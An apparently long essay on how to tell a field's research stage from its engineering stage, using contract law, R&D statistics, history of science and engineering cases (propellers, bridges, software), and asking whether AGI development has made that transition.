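# Research and engineering as stages of a field, and how to tell whether AGI work has passed from one to the other

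## What separates research from engineering

Research and engineering, as stages of a technical field, differ in what the people working in it can promise. Suppose a county asks a construction firm for an ordinary road bridge. The firm has built such bridges before, so once it has surveyed the ground it can offer a design, a price and an opening date. It can also sign a contract under which it bears the loss if the price was too low. If a government instead asks a laboratory for a room-temperature superconductor, it wants a material that carries electric current without resistance and without the deep cooling or extreme pressure that known superconductors need. The laboratory can promise to hire good physicists, make and measure a number of candidate materials, and publish the results. It cannot promise the superconductor, because nobody knows which compound to make or whether a suitable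 one exists. Doubling the budget would pay for more attempts, but nobody knows how many the job will take.

The US government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), reflect the same difference. Under FAR's *36.207 Pricing fixed-price construction contracts*, agencies generally buy construction at a firm fixed price. According to FAR's *35.002 General*, agencies buying research mostly cannot describe the work or methods precisely in advance, and they find it hard to judge how likely an approach is to succeed or how much effort it needs. They therefore usually reimburse a laboratory's costs, though they may use a fixed price in some cases, such as a minor research project with well-defined objectives and a trusted cost estimate. The choice of contract thus depends more on how well someone can estimate the work than on whether it is called research.

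A field is in its *research stage*, relative to a stated goal, when at least one idea the goal requires is missing, meaning that nobody yet has the necessary concept or method in working form. The field is in its *engineering stage* when people can reach the goal with known methods and enough resources. They then have what may informally be called a *decent handle* on the subject, which means they can predict which designs will work, roughly how well, and at what cost. Expense doesn't determine the stage, since a very long bridge may cost billions and take a decade but still require only engineering, while a missing idea may cost almost nothing once somebody has it.

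Dates are hard to predict in the research stage because nobody knows how many problems lie ahead. In *An Overview of Innovation* (1986), an essay on how new products come about, the engineer Kline and the economist Rosenberg compare this to a mountain walk. The walker reaches what looked like the summit and finds that it hid another rise. Similarly, an innovator solves problem A, expecting to be finished, and discovers problem B, and then C behind B.

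A field can be in both stages at once, because a stage is relative to a goal. Manufacturers build magnets for hospital scanners to order, with coils of superconducting wire in liquid helium. Superconductivity is engineering for that purpose, but finding a material that superconducts at room temperature is still research. Medicine in 1945 was also in both stages, depending on the disease. *Science, the Endless Frontier*, reissued by the US National Science Foundation, NSF (2023), is the report that Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime science, wrote for the President that year. It describes how government coordination had taken penicillin from the early laboratory stage to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have needed. By then, making more penicillin was a task for factories. But for many other illnesses nobody knew an adequate prevention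 or cure, and Bush wrote that more doctors and hospitals would not be fully useful without more knowledge of the body and of disease.

### The official categories

Governments already sort research into types, and it would be convenient if the types matched the stages. The usual scheme is that of the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the seventh edition of a handbook for statisticians. National experts agreed the first version at a meeting in Frascati, Italy, in June 1963, and by the OECD's account it has become the standard for measuring research and development (R&D) worldwide. It has three categories:

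- *Basic research* is experimental or theoretical work that seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular use in view.
- *Applied research* is original investigation that also seeks new knowledge, but mainly for a specific practical aim.
- *Experimental development* is systematic work that draws on research and practical experience, and adds to knowledge, in order to make new products or processes or improve existing ones.

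In polymer chemistry, studying a class of polymerisation reactions under various conditions is basic research. Tuning one of those reactions to yield polymers with given mechanical properties is applied research, and scaling the tuned process up from the laboratory is experimental development.

The OECD's three categories of R&D (basic research, applied research and experimental development) describe types of activity. The OECD recommends applying them project by project, according to the expected use of the results, because the same staff in the same unit may do all three. A statistician can therefore classify every project without learning whether the field lacks an idea. To count as R&D, work must be novel, creative, uncertain, systematic, and reproducible or transferable. The uncertainty criterion doesn't show whether an idea is missing either, because uncertainty about cost or time is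 enough to meet it. A carmaker that tests an unfamiliar technology for its next model is doing experimental development, even though nobody doubts that it will produce the car.

A field in its engineering stage still does research, sometimes a great deal. Kline and Rosenberg report that a power station burned 7 pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity in 1910, but less than nine-tenths of a pound by the 1960s. The improvement came from better alloys, boilers and turbines, without any sudden major change in the product or the process. Some of the metallurgy was surely research by any definition, but power stations could already generate electricity without it. A field in its research stage also builds things. Physicists looking for new superconductors build furnaces, presses and test devices. The OECD counts a prototype as R&D if it is used to test a concept at high risk of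 failure, but not if it is a pre-production unit used to obtain a certificate. A working prototype is therefore weak evidence that the research is over.

Even within a single project, it is hard to tell when research ends. In defence and aerospace, the OECD relies on "engineering judgement" to decide when novelty ends and routine work begins. Its example is a fighter-bomber that has reached flight testing. The maker may need up to ten more airframes to fit the aircraft into a larger air defence system, and that work is partly experimental development and partly routine. The operational trials that follow count as routine unless they reveal a problem that requires new development, in which case the project returns to R&D.

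Similarly, a whole field can have a goal that looks like plain engineering but turns out to need an idea nobody has. The difference is that, by the definitions above, the field was in its research stage all along and people had misjudged it. The stage depends on what is known and what the goal requires, not on how confident people are.

### The linear model and its critics

Talk of stages easily suggests the linear model of innovation, an older picture in which basic research leads to applied research and development, then to production and diffusion. Some writers trace the model to Bush's report, but Benoît Godin found in *The Linear Model of Innovation* that nobody had documented its precise source, and that those who used or criticised the model rarely cited one.

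The model named after Bush does have a basis in what he wrote. He said that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends" and yields general knowledge, a "scientific capital" from which practical applications must draw. In his account, applied research then finds complete answers to particular problems. He called basic research "the pacemaker of technological progress" and argued that the government should pay universities to do it, since commercial pressure kept most industrial laboratories from doing much of it. But his account was more careful than the model. He noted that many important discoveries came out of experiments with quite different purposes, and that nobody could accurately predict the results of any one investigation.

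In *Completing the Bush Model*, a talk for the fiftieth anniversary of Bush's report, the political scientist Donald Stokes explained how the report came to be reduced to a diagram. Scientists after the war wanted federal money without federal control, he said. Bush's plan to achieve this through a self-governing agency with broad powers failed, so his account of how science leads to technology became the justification instead. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States raised budgets for almost all branches of science, not only for rockets, because it expected the research to lead to technology.

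Kline and Rosenberg object that the linear model has no feedback. Designers learn from failed tests, sales and users, and then redesign, which is how products come to work at all. They also deny that science usually comes first. They see design as the central activity, and say most designers get by on what they and their colleagues already know. Their example is a carburettor that must mix fuel and air far more thoroughly than existing ones. The engineer first asks whether a known device will do the job, then asks colleagues, then searches the literature, then consults the experts in the field. It makes sense to start research only when all of these have failed. This gives a usable meaning to "known methods". An idea that one firm doesn't know is missing only if the whole search fails to find it.

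Influence also runs from technology to science. Ludwig Prandtl had to invent a form of analysis to study the flow of air over wings, and it later grew into a branch of mathematics. Pasteur's work would have been impossible without the microscope. Technology can also improve without a scientific explanation. When Kline and Rosenberg wrote, people had been building better bicycles for a century, though nobody had an acceptable analysis of why a bicycle with a rider stays up. Kline and Rosenberg propose replacing the linear model with a "chain-linked" one, in which a chain runs from design through production to marketing, with feedback at every link. Designers can draw on stored knowledge and research at any point along it. The model still allows for new science to start a new industry, as with semiconductors and lasers, but they regard such cases as rare.

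Stokes argues against the other half of the picture, the idea that research lies on a single scale from basic to applied. Louis Pasteur belongs at both ends of that scale, because he wanted to understand disease at the deepest level and also to save silkworms, sheep and wine. Stokes therefore asks two questions about a piece of research: whether it seeks fundamental understanding, and whether considerations of use inspire it. Only the first is true of Niels Bohr's work on the atom, only the second of Thomas Edison's on electric light, and both of Pasteur's. Irving Langmuir's work was later of the same type as Pasteur's. He became fascinated by the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured, which no scientist had seen until the technology produced them. His study of them won a Nobel Prize and laid the basis for company patents. Stokes would replace the single scale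 with two loosely coupled paths, one of understanding and one of know-how, each of which at times advances alone and at times pushes the other forward. Motive is therefore a poor guide to the stage of a field, since a company team with a product in mind may find the missing idea.

These objections successfully refute the fixed sequence. They do less to undermine the idea that knowledge may or may not be sufficient for a given goal, and the critics themselves rely on that idea. Kline and Rosenberg write that knowledge in the physical and biological sciences tends to move from description to classification, then to general rules, and in some sciences to models that predict. A skilled engineer can design at once from knowledge that is predictive "with regard to the particular problems in hand". Otherwise, engineers have to build a best guess, test it, redesign it and test again, which usually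 takes much longer and costs more. Their examples from the mid-1980s include new alloys. No good theory predicted how untried combinations of materials would behave, and the superconductor laboratory is in much the same position.

This needs two qualifications. First, by the same account, jet engine manufacturers lacked an adequate science of combustion but still delivered engines, slowly and expensively, by starting from designs that had worked before. Accumulated practice, as well as theory, can therefore give engineers a decent handle on a problem. Second, Kline and Rosenberg prefer to describe uncertainty as a continuous range, from a new colour of car paint at one end to the first moon landing at the other. Many goals fall in between, where known methods will probably work but nobody is quite sure.

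### AGI as a goal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the general problem-solving ability of humans. The essay *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* similarly defines it as a system that thinks, plans, learns and solves problems as a human does and at a human level of competence. The AI company Anthropic uses a different threshold for what it calls "powerful AI", which has intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* treats Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI as a forecast of AGI.

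In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen defines AGI as something that changes the world on a very large scale in the same way humanity does, by working out how to work things out and using the results to make powerful artefacts. A narrow program that found a way to manufacture objects atom by atom would not qualify, however dangerous it was. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, he later debated with Abram Demski when a general intelligence that improves itself quickly and without bound would arrive, which is a more demanding standard than human-level ability.

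People who disagree about whether AGI is now mostly engineering may have different goals in mind. In a 2023 interview quoted in *The case for AGI by 2030*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was asked when AI would reach something like human level. He replied, "It depends on the thresholds." He thought a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person through an hour of conversation might be two or three years away. The methods that suffice for that conversation could still lack an idea needed for prize-winning science or unbounded self-improvement.

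The stage matters for forecasts and funding because engineers can estimate a date from the work and resources that remain. When an unknown number of ideas is still missing, the plausible dates spread over decades. If funders then back only what helps within ten years, slower projects get nothing, as Benson-Tilsen warned. The stage also matters for safety because building AGI could become engineering while controlling it still requires a missing idea. Demski argued in the debate with Benson-Tilsen that developers can retry a failed attempt at capability but may get no second chance after a failure of control.

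## Theories of how a field matures

Historians, sociologists and engineers have given different accounts of how a field leaves its research stage. Thomas Kuhn studied the history of physics and chemistry, while a group of German researchers asked when outsiders could steer science. Edward Constant and Walter Vincenti wrote about aircraft, and Mary Shaw compared software with older kinds of engineering. They disagree about what marks the change and about whether engineers need a theory before they can rely on their methods. As a result, their accounts can imply dates for the same technology that are decades or even centuries apart.

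### Competing schools and normal science

Kuhn (1996) gave the best-known account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, first published in 1962. He argued that a young science usually contains several competing schools, each concentrating on the effects it can explain best. One of his examples is the study of electricity in the early eighteenth century. Some researchers thought that attraction was fundamental and that repulsion was a kind of mechanical rebound. Others treated both as equally basic, but could explain only the simplest cases of conduction. A third group started from conduction and thought of electricity as a fluid, which made attraction and repulsion hard to explain.

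Then one piece of work wins over most of the researchers. In the study of electricity, it was Benjamin Franklin's theory, which explained the Leyden jar (a glass jar that stores electric charge) and, about equally well, nearly all the other known effects. It never quite explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but it didn't need to be complete. Kuhn called such an achievement a *paradigm*. It has to be impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to work on.

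Scientists publish differently once their field has a shared paradigm. An early writer on electricity had to build the subject from its foundations and defend them, usually in a book that any educated person could read. Researchers who share a paradigm can leave the foundations to textbooks and write short articles for colleagues who already accept them. Kuhn also associated the move to a shared paradigm with the founding of specialist journals and societies.

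*Normal science* is the research that follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains that scientists get both their puzzles and the tools to solve them from the paradigm. They measure constants more precisely, extend the theory to new cases and try to remove discrepancies. Because they know exactly what to expect, they notice when something doesn't fit, even though they aren't looking for new kinds of phenomena. If serious anomalies accumulate, the field may go through a crisis and adopt a different paradigm. So a field that matures in Kuhn's sense can later lose its agreement on fundamentals.

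Early critics complained that Kuhn had left the role of paradigms unclear. According to *Kuhn and the Discovery of Paradigms* (2010), he worked out a precise meaning only in reply to them, and in the 1970s settled on the paradigm as an exemplar, a solved problem that scientists use as a model for solving others. In a 1969 postscript, he also conceded that a field's early schools have paradigms of their own. The kind of paradigm changes when the field matures, and only the later kind makes steady puzzle-solving possible. An observer therefore can't date the transition simply by looking for the first paradigm.

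Kuhn's account is also limited for anyone with a practical goal. He used "puzzle" to mean a problem that researchers have good reason to think they can solve with the tools they have. He pointed out that finding a cure for cancer may not be a puzzle in this sense, because there may be no cure. He also thought normal science seems to advance so fast partly because scientists choose problems that only their own lack of ingenuity could keep them from solving. A field can therefore solve its puzzles for years and still be in the research stage for something the public wants from it.

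### Finalization

In the 1970s Gernot Böhme, Wolfgang van den Daele and Wolfgang Krohn, working at a Max Planck institute in Starnberg, extended Kuhn's account to explain when people outside a science can set its direction. They called their thesis *finalization*, from the Latin *finis*, an end or purpose, and divided a science's development into three phases.

In the *exploratory* phase, researchers have no theory to organise their work, so they collect, classify and proceed by trial and error. A sponsor can choose the problems, but nobody can tell whether the work will solve them. In the *paradigmatic* phase, researchers are building a central theory, and its gaps determine what they should work on next. A sponsor who insists on practical goals will mostly get in the way. The *post-paradigmatic* phase begins when the central theory is complete enough for its domain. Researchers then develop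 special theories for particular purposes, and industry or government can decide which ones, because the central theory no longer determines the choice. The Starnberg group called the transition to this last phase finalization.

Fluid mechanics is one example of how a field matures. By the middle of the nineteenth century, Claude-Louis Navier and George Gabriel Stokes had derived the equations of motion for a viscous fluid, but engineers couldn't solve them for the flow around a ship's hull or a wing. In 1904 Ludwig Prandtl proposed that, in many such flows, viscosity matters only in a thin layer next to the surface. Engineers could then calculate the flow in that layer separately from the flow outside it. Prandtl added a special theory to the basic equations without revising them. Over the next decades, aviation largely determined which flows he and his successors studied.

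The example also shows that finalization differs from the engineering stage. Engineers needed a new idea, the boundary layer, to calculate the drag on a wing, and it came about sixty years after the central theory was in place. In 1929 the physicist Paul Dirac wrote that physicists already knew the laws underlying the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was that the equations were too complicated to solve. Physicists looking for a room-temperature superconductor still face that difficulty.

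The thesis led to a bitter public dispute in West Germany. Opponents saw it as an argument for state planning of research, and in 1976 several of them contributed to a book against what they considered ideological planning. Gunnar Andersson, a philosopher in the tradition of Karl Popper, called his chapter "Freedom or finalization of research?" (in German). The Starnberg group had in fact argued that steering a science too early would fail, but it welcomed the prospect of society setting goals for mature sciences. In a summary of the thesis, Böhme and his colleagues wrote of "a growing coincidence of theoretical aims and social norms".

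Popper's followers objected on less political grounds that scientists can never know that a theory is complete, since any theory may turn out to be false. The Starnberg group could answer with Werner Heisenberg's notion of a closed theory, one that small changes cannot improve within its own domain. Classical mechanics is closed in this sense. Einstein showed where it stops working, but bridge designers still use it. This seems a good answer for practical goals, because a bridge designer doesn't need a theory that holds near the speed of light. It is less helpful for judging a new theory, before anyone has found the limits of its domain.

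Critics also said that the thesis confused science with technology, and that using a finished theory for a practical purpose is just applied science. Prandtl's case counts against this, since he produced new theory. Pasteur's work is a more damaging objection to the thesis, because his practical goals helped him build the theory of disease while it was still incomplete. The claim that outside goals are useless in the middle phase is therefore too strong.

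In the same summary, the group gave two reasons besides complete theories why sciences lose control over their own direction. Some sciences, such as psychology, partly give up looking for causal explanations and study functions instead, and some problems force researchers to combine ecological approaches with the usual analytical ones. In either case, outsiders can steer a science that has no mature theory. So a government's success in directing a field towards a goal doesn't show that the field knows how to reach it.

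### Normal and radical design

Edward Constant, a historian of technology, applied Kuhn's ideas to machines in *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980). He described communities of engineers who share a tradition of practice, much as scientists doing normal science share a paradigm, and who keep improving a type of machine that already works. In the 1920s, aircraft engineers had such a tradition in the propeller-driving piston engine, whose performance was improving every year.

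Constant used the idea of a *presumptive anomaly* to explain why some engineers gave up on it anyway. A presumptive anomaly arises when science implies that the conventional machine will fail or do badly under future conditions, or that something quite different would do much better. By the late 1920s, aerodynamic theory implied that a well-streamlined aircraft could fly at close to the speed of sound, but that propellers would become inefficient at such speeds because their tips move faster than the aircraft and reach the speed of sound first. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently concluded that aircraft needed a different kind of engine. Whittle ran a turbojet on the ground in 1937, and one of von Ohain's powered an aircraft in flight in August 1939.

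Vincenti, a Stanford aeronautical engineer who later took up history, developed the distinction in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). In *normal design*, engineers know from the outset how the device works (its "operational principle") and how its parts are usually arranged (its "normal configuration"). They can presume that a competent design along these lines will do the job. In *radical design*, they don't know how best to arrange the parts and may not even know how the device should work. They can't presume success, and they are trying to make something that works well enough to be worth developing.

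On this account, the transition comes when a community settles on a principle and a configuration. One device can make the transition while an alternative with the same purpose is still radical. In 1937, designing a piston engine for an aeroplane was normal design, while Whittle's work on the jet engine was radical. Engineers can also settle on a configuration without understanding everything that happens inside it, as they did with combustion in jet engines.

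Vincenti's study of propellers shows how engineers working on a normal design can make up for an inadequate theory. When William Durand and Everett Lesley began their tests at Stanford in 1916, engineers agreed on what an aircraft propeller was and could analyse one by treating each short strip of a blade as a small wing. But the results were not accurate enough to match a propeller to a particular engine and airframe. Aerodynamics researchers at the time hoped that engineers would one day use formulas without constantly going back to experiment, but admitted that they could not yet do so.

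Durand and Lesley therefore made 48 model propellers with different blade shapes, spaced fairly regularly over the range of forms that designers might want. They ran each model in a wind tunnel at different airspeeds and speeds of rotation, and recorded its thrust and the power it absorbed. Their follow-up report, *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II*, extended the range with 16 models of other forms, sections or pitch ratios (how steeply the blades are set). It also covered tests of a variable-pitch propeller and of pairs of right- and left-handed propellers in series.

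They did not have to test every combination of size and speed, because some theory does help here. Take propellers of one shape, with diameter D, turning n times a second while the aircraft moves at speed V through air of density ρ. If the effects of viscosity and compressibility are small, the ratio V/(nD) settles the values of two numbers, which in modern notation are:

- the thrust coefficient, C_T = T/(ρn²D⁴), where T is the thrust
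- the power coefficient, C_P = P/(ρn³D⁵), where P is the power the propeller absorbs

The efficiency is the useful power divided by the power absorbed, TV/P, which equals C_T/C_P multiplied by V/(nD). A designer can therefore read the coefficients off a chart for a small model and calculate how a large propeller of the same shape will perform.

Durand and Lesley checked this assumption about scale in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*. They tested five full-sized propellers on an aeroplane and compared the results with those of similar models in the wind tunnel. The efficiencies were close, but thrust and power were 6 to 10 per cent higher in flight than the models had indicated. Designers could allow for an error of that size once they knew about it.

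Vincenti called the method *parameter variation*. Engineers repeatedly measure a device's performance while systematically changing its shape or working conditions. He stressed that this could provide design data without waiting for an adequate theory, and could succeed even if no theory ever came. In this case, theoretical work did follow. *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* used the measurements to examine whether the usual physical explanation of propellers was sound. Durand later produced the six-volume *Aerodynamic Theory*, according to Stanford Libraries' *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*.

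Parameter variation can give a field a reasonable understanding of a device whose principle is settled, but it is a poor way to look for a missing principle. Durand and Lesley could choose which parameters to vary because they already knew what a propeller looked like. Whittle couldn't have found the turbojet by varying the pitch and width of propeller blades, however many he tested.

### From craft to professional engineering

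In *Prospects for an engineering discipline of software* (1990), the computer scientist Mary Shaw looked at older branches of engineering to see what software might become, and found that they had started as crafts. In a craft, talented amateurs and virtuosos build things by intuition, waste material, and casually pass on what they know. When demand grows, people start to produce for sale, and this *commercial production* needs skilled workers, established procedures, and attention to cost. *Professional engineering* begins when a science has developed around the commercial practice and educated practitioners use it to analyse designs before building them.

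Steve McConnell (2001), in *Art, Science, and Engineering*, explained what drives the last step. Commercial producers run into some problems they can't solve by trial and error. If enough money depends on solving them, people develop a science to do it, and its theories eventually improve the practice. He placed Reims Cathedral, completed around 1290, in the commercial stage. Its builders more or less understood their materials and could put up a great building, but they could not have built the Sydney Opera House. Its engineers used computer models to calculate how little material would safely support it.

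Shaw's main example in a later set of lecture slides, *Progress toward an Engineering Discipline of Software*, is bridges. Roman builders improved their bridges by watching them fail and repairing them. They did not deliberately use mathematics to determine size or shape, yet their construction methods lasted until the nineteenth century. From the Renaissance on, builders made longer and lighter spans using rules of thumb about proportions. Meanwhile, scientists worked on how forces combine and how beams bend. Shaw says the hardest part was identifying the right basic concepts, such as force. She dates good theories to about 1700, tables of the properties of materials to 1750, formal analysis of a bridge structure to 1850 and a systematic theory to 1950. Her date for good theories is early for bending, since Coulomb presented his work on it in 1773 and Navier published his in 1826. Today,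 Pennsylvania's transport department requires designers of simple bridges to use its software, which handles spans of 18 to 200 feet from the problem statement to the drawings.

Shaw says that engineering lets ordinary people do what formerly took virtuosos. On one slide she gives a common definition, that engineers apply scientific knowledge to practical problems, and on the next she replaces "scientific" with "codified". She prefers science where it exists, but systematic knowledge of what has worked can also be enough. She says science itself often comes from people gradually codifying practice.

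Shaw has remained cautious about software. In 1990 she wrote that software engineering was not yet a true engineering discipline but could become one. According to *Prospects for an Engineering Discipline of Software* (Shaw, 2002), the term "software engineering" expressed an aspiration when NATO used it as the name of a 1968 workshop. It had since come to refer to a collection of management processes, tools and design activities that still differed a good deal from older engineering. InfoQ (2015) reported from one of her talks that exploiting a technology takes both management techniques and codified knowledge, and that software developers had got much further with the management. In the later slides she asks "But is it 'Engineering' yet?" and lists reasons for doubt, including 378 data leaks in the United States in 2016 and a faulty update that destroyed a Japanese X-ray satellite.

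Some practitioners doubt that software is on this path. Coding Horror's *Software Engineering* quotes Tom DeMarco, who wrote an influential book on measuring and controlling software projects in the 1980s. He had come to think that software engineering was an idea whose time had come and gone, because software development would always be somewhat experimental. He has a point, because a customer who wants exactly what an existing program does can copy it, so much new work is new by definition. But Shaw and McConnell can reply that a great deal of software work repeats what has been done before. McConnell lists payroll programs, inventory systems, compilers and databases, which developers have written so often that they should need less original design than they usually get. He suggests treating the reusable parts of past projects as solved problems in Kuhn's sense.

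### How long software technologies took

Shaw's stages have no timetable. Samuel Redwine and William Riddle supplied one in 1985, from case studies of software technologies that people had begun to develop mainly in the 1960s and 1970s. Locklear (2019), in *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security*, describes their six phases and the events that separate them:

- *Basic research.* People investigate ideas until they have a key idea or a clear statement of the problem.
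- *Concept formulation.* Researchers circulate ideas and solve parts of the problem, until somebody presents a clear solution in a paper or a demonstration.
- *Development and extension.* People try the technology out and generalise it, until it has usable capabilities.
- *Internal enhancement and exploration.* The developers apply it to real problems and write training material. The phase ends when outsiders start to use it.
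- *External enhancement and exploration.* A wider group does the same, until there is substantial evidence that the technology is valuable.
- *Popularization.* Vendors sell versions of production quality, and use spreads. Redwine and Riddle set milestones at 40 and 70 per cent of the community.

Redwine and Riddle concluded that a technology takes about 15 to 20 years to become ready for popularization. Their cases took from 11 to 23 years, with a mean of 17. Pfleeger (1998), in *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering*, counts these years from concept formulation, while Locklear counts them from basic research. If Pfleeger is right, the count starts only when people already have the key idea or at least know what the problem is. The figure then mostly measures how long they took to make an idea usable, and leaves out the time earlier researchers spent looking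 for it. Pfleeger's reading fits with the difficulty of saying when basic research on anything began.

The sample is also small. Locklear gives the number of cases as 17 in one place and 14 in another. Pfleeger criticises Redwine and Riddle for a loose notion of technology, which covered the operating system Unix, the whole field of formal verification, and a US Air Force regulation. By Locklear's account, Redwine and Riddle said that they had too few cases to establish a typical course, and that it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to predict how long one technology will take from how long others took. Some writers quote 15 to 20 years as a rule, which is a stronger claim than Redwine and Riddle made.

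Shaw, one of the founders of software architecture (the study of how to organise large programs), found the phases useful for describing the field, but the dates depended on when she looked. In *The Coming-of-Age of Software Architecture Research* (2001), she judged the field to be well into development and extension, with its technologies not yet mature. *The Golden Age of Software Architecture* (Shaw and Clements, 2006) dated development and extension to 1995–2000 and the start of popularization to 2000. By the later dating, popularization had already begun when Shaw made her 2001 judgment. The phases also overlapped, with basic research lasting until 1994 and concept formulation beginning in 1992, so an observer who expects a clean break between phases will probably not find one.

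An idea sometimes reaches users in a different form from the one its inventors had in mind. Redwine and Riddle traced the development, up to 1984, of abstract data types, a way of organising programs so that each part hides its internal workings from the others. Shaw adds that the idea never came into wide use directly, and that programmers got it as part of object-oriented programming, after language designers had combined it with inheritance.

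### Where the accounts disagree

The theories conflict most plainly over when software engineering matured. Redwine and Riddle placed it in their final phase, popularization, as of 1983, but in 1990 Shaw argued that it was not yet an engineering discipline. They disagreed because they used different criteria, not because they disputed any fact about software. Redwine and Riddle asked whether practitioners had taken up certain methods, while Shaw asked whether practitioners could analyse a design and predict how the finished program would behave. Shaw's question bears more directly on whether a field understands its subject reasonably well, since people adopt methods for many reasons. Pfleeger notes that companies embraced a scheme for rating the maturity of their software processes well before anyone began to study its effects, and that the Department of Defense imposed the programming language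 Ada.

The gap is much wider for bridges. By Vincenti's test, a Roman stone arch was a normal design, because builders knew how it worked and what parts it had, and they could expect a new one to stand. Shaw would call the same work craft, and she dates formal analysis of bridges to about 1850. The finalization thesis would date maturity by the theory of forces and materials, which would put it between the late seventeenth century and Navier's work in the 1820s. Kuhn was writing about sciences, so his account would date the maturity of mechanics but not of bridge building.

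With propellers, the central theory came first. Physicists had the equations for a viscous fluid by the 1840s, before anybody had built a successful aeroplane. Propellers became a normal design once the first aeroplanes had flown, but designers could predict their performance accurately only after Durand and Lesley had published their charts, the first of them in 1917. As in bridge building, where theory came last, the theory did not arrive at the same time as engineers' ability to make reliable promises.

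The accounts also differ in what they require of a field. The Starnberg group's main route to finalization requires a theory that is complete for its domain. Kuhn requires only a shared example of a solved problem, even if it leaves some effects unexplained, as Franklin's did with at least one basic effect. Shaw asks for codified knowledge, preferably scientific, that lets engineers predict what they will get. Constant and Vincenti require a settled principle and configuration, along with grounds for presuming success, which can come from measurement as well as theory. Redwine and Riddle require only evidence of value and a growing number of users.

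Vincenti's presumption of success comes closest to the engineering stage as defined above, but it holds only for designs similar to ones already tried. Designers could trust Durand and Lesley's charts within the range of blade shapes they covered. In 1847 a railway bridge over the river Dee at Chester, whose cast-iron girders were unusually long for the type, collapsed under a train. Its engineers had used an accepted kind of design and had long experience of iron, but they relied on both too far outside the range of earlier bridges. Engineers with a good theory can foresee such a limit, as Whittle used aerodynamics to foresee the limits of propellers. Theory therefore matters most when a goal is far from what people have already built. This is also part of the more recent dispute over whether machine learning is a form of alchemy.

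## Tests for whether a field has a decent handle on its subject

The engineers of the Dee bridge thought they had a decent handle on cast-iron girders, and their long experience seemed to confirm this. Finding their mistake before the collapse would have required evidence other than that experience. An outsider could apply at least eight tests to a field. Five can give an answer before anyone reaches the field's goal, and the other three depend mostly on results.

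### Tests to apply in advance

The most direct test is whether people can predict how a design will perform before they build it. In June 1977 the US Navy launched an experimental navigation satellite, NTS-2. Physicists had calculated from the theory of relativity that its atomic clock would run faster than clocks on the ground by 446.5 parts in a trillion. The measured difference was 442.5. Designers of the Global Positioning System could therefore correct for the effect in advance.

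Accurate prediction is a misleading test when people predict the wrong quantity. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State could calculate quite accurately how far its deck would bend under traffic and a steady wind. They didn't calculate how air flowing around the deck would make it twist, and in November 1940, four months after opening, the bridge collapsed in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Scaling laws carry a similar risk, because a developer who can predict a language model's loss may still be unable to predict what the model can do.

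A second test is whether somebody has produced a proof of concept for every core element of the goal. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen proposed it in his 2025 debate with Abram Demski about AGI. He said that a bridge becomes far more likely if people are trying to build the first one, but that forecasting when they will finish requires knowing what the bridge needs and how much of that is unresolved. Before forecasting "a few years", he would want to have seen a proof of concept for the core elements. He suspected Demski of being unclear about whether the AI systems of 2025 were already such a proof of concept.

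Demski thought people might succeed without meeting this requirement. If AI tools became good enough to search and combine all existing ideas about AI and easily turn them into working programs, he gave a 30 per cent chance that people could create strongly superhuman AI within a few more years. That may be a reasonable bet on research going well, but it gives much less assurance than a bridge builder can.

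NASA came close to meeting Benson-Tilsen's requirement before it landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969. In 1965 and 1966, crews of its Gemini spacecraft stayed in orbit for two weeks, worked outside the cabin and docked with another vehicle, and a robotic probe landed softly on the Moon. The Apollo plan depended on all of these.

A small proof of concept can mislead if its mechanism gets weaker as the device grows. A quantum computer stores information in *qubits*, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and for some problems it needs far fewer steps than an ordinary computer. In 2001 a team from IBM and Stanford used seven atomic nuclei in a molecule as qubits to factor 15. But with their way of preparing the nuclei, the usable signal shrinks exponentially as the number of nuclei rises, so designing bigger molecules alone could not have produced a useful machine.

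An outsider can also check whether engineers can break the goal into parts they know how to make. The builders of the Channel Tunnel, which opened in 1994, could do this. Surveys had located a layer of soft, nearly watertight chalk, tunnelling machines had bored through similar rock, and trains already ran through long tunnels elsewhere.

Such a breakdown can leave out the difficulty of combining the parts. Between 1946 and 1961 the United States spent about a billion dollars on a nuclear-powered aircraft. Reactors, jet engines and large bombers all worked, and in ground tests engineers ran jet engines on heat from a reactor. But they never built a reactor that was powerful enough to drive the aircraft and, with its radiation shield, light enough for the aircraft to carry.

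Another sign of a decent handle is that people can trace failures to their causes. After two Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of thousands of flights. The metal eventually cracked from fatigue at the corner of an opening, so designers of later jets knew what to guard against.

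However, people can know the cause of a problem without knowing how to fix it. In 1949 Linus Pauling and his colleagues traced sickle cell disease to an abnormal form of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. American regulators didn't approve a drug for it until 1998. For most of the time in between, doctors could explain the disease but do little to treat it.

The last advance test is whether people know what will not work, and why. Following Sadi Carnot's work of 1824, physicists showed that a heat engine running between two temperatures, measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_cold/T_hot of the heat that drives it into work. With steam at 850 kelvin and cooling water at 300, the limit is about 65 per cent. If an inventor promises 80 per cent at those temperatures, an engineer can reject the design without looking at the drawings. A record of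 failed attempts is much less useful, because somebody who has tested a thousand compounds without finding a room-temperature superconductor can't say whether the next one will fail too.

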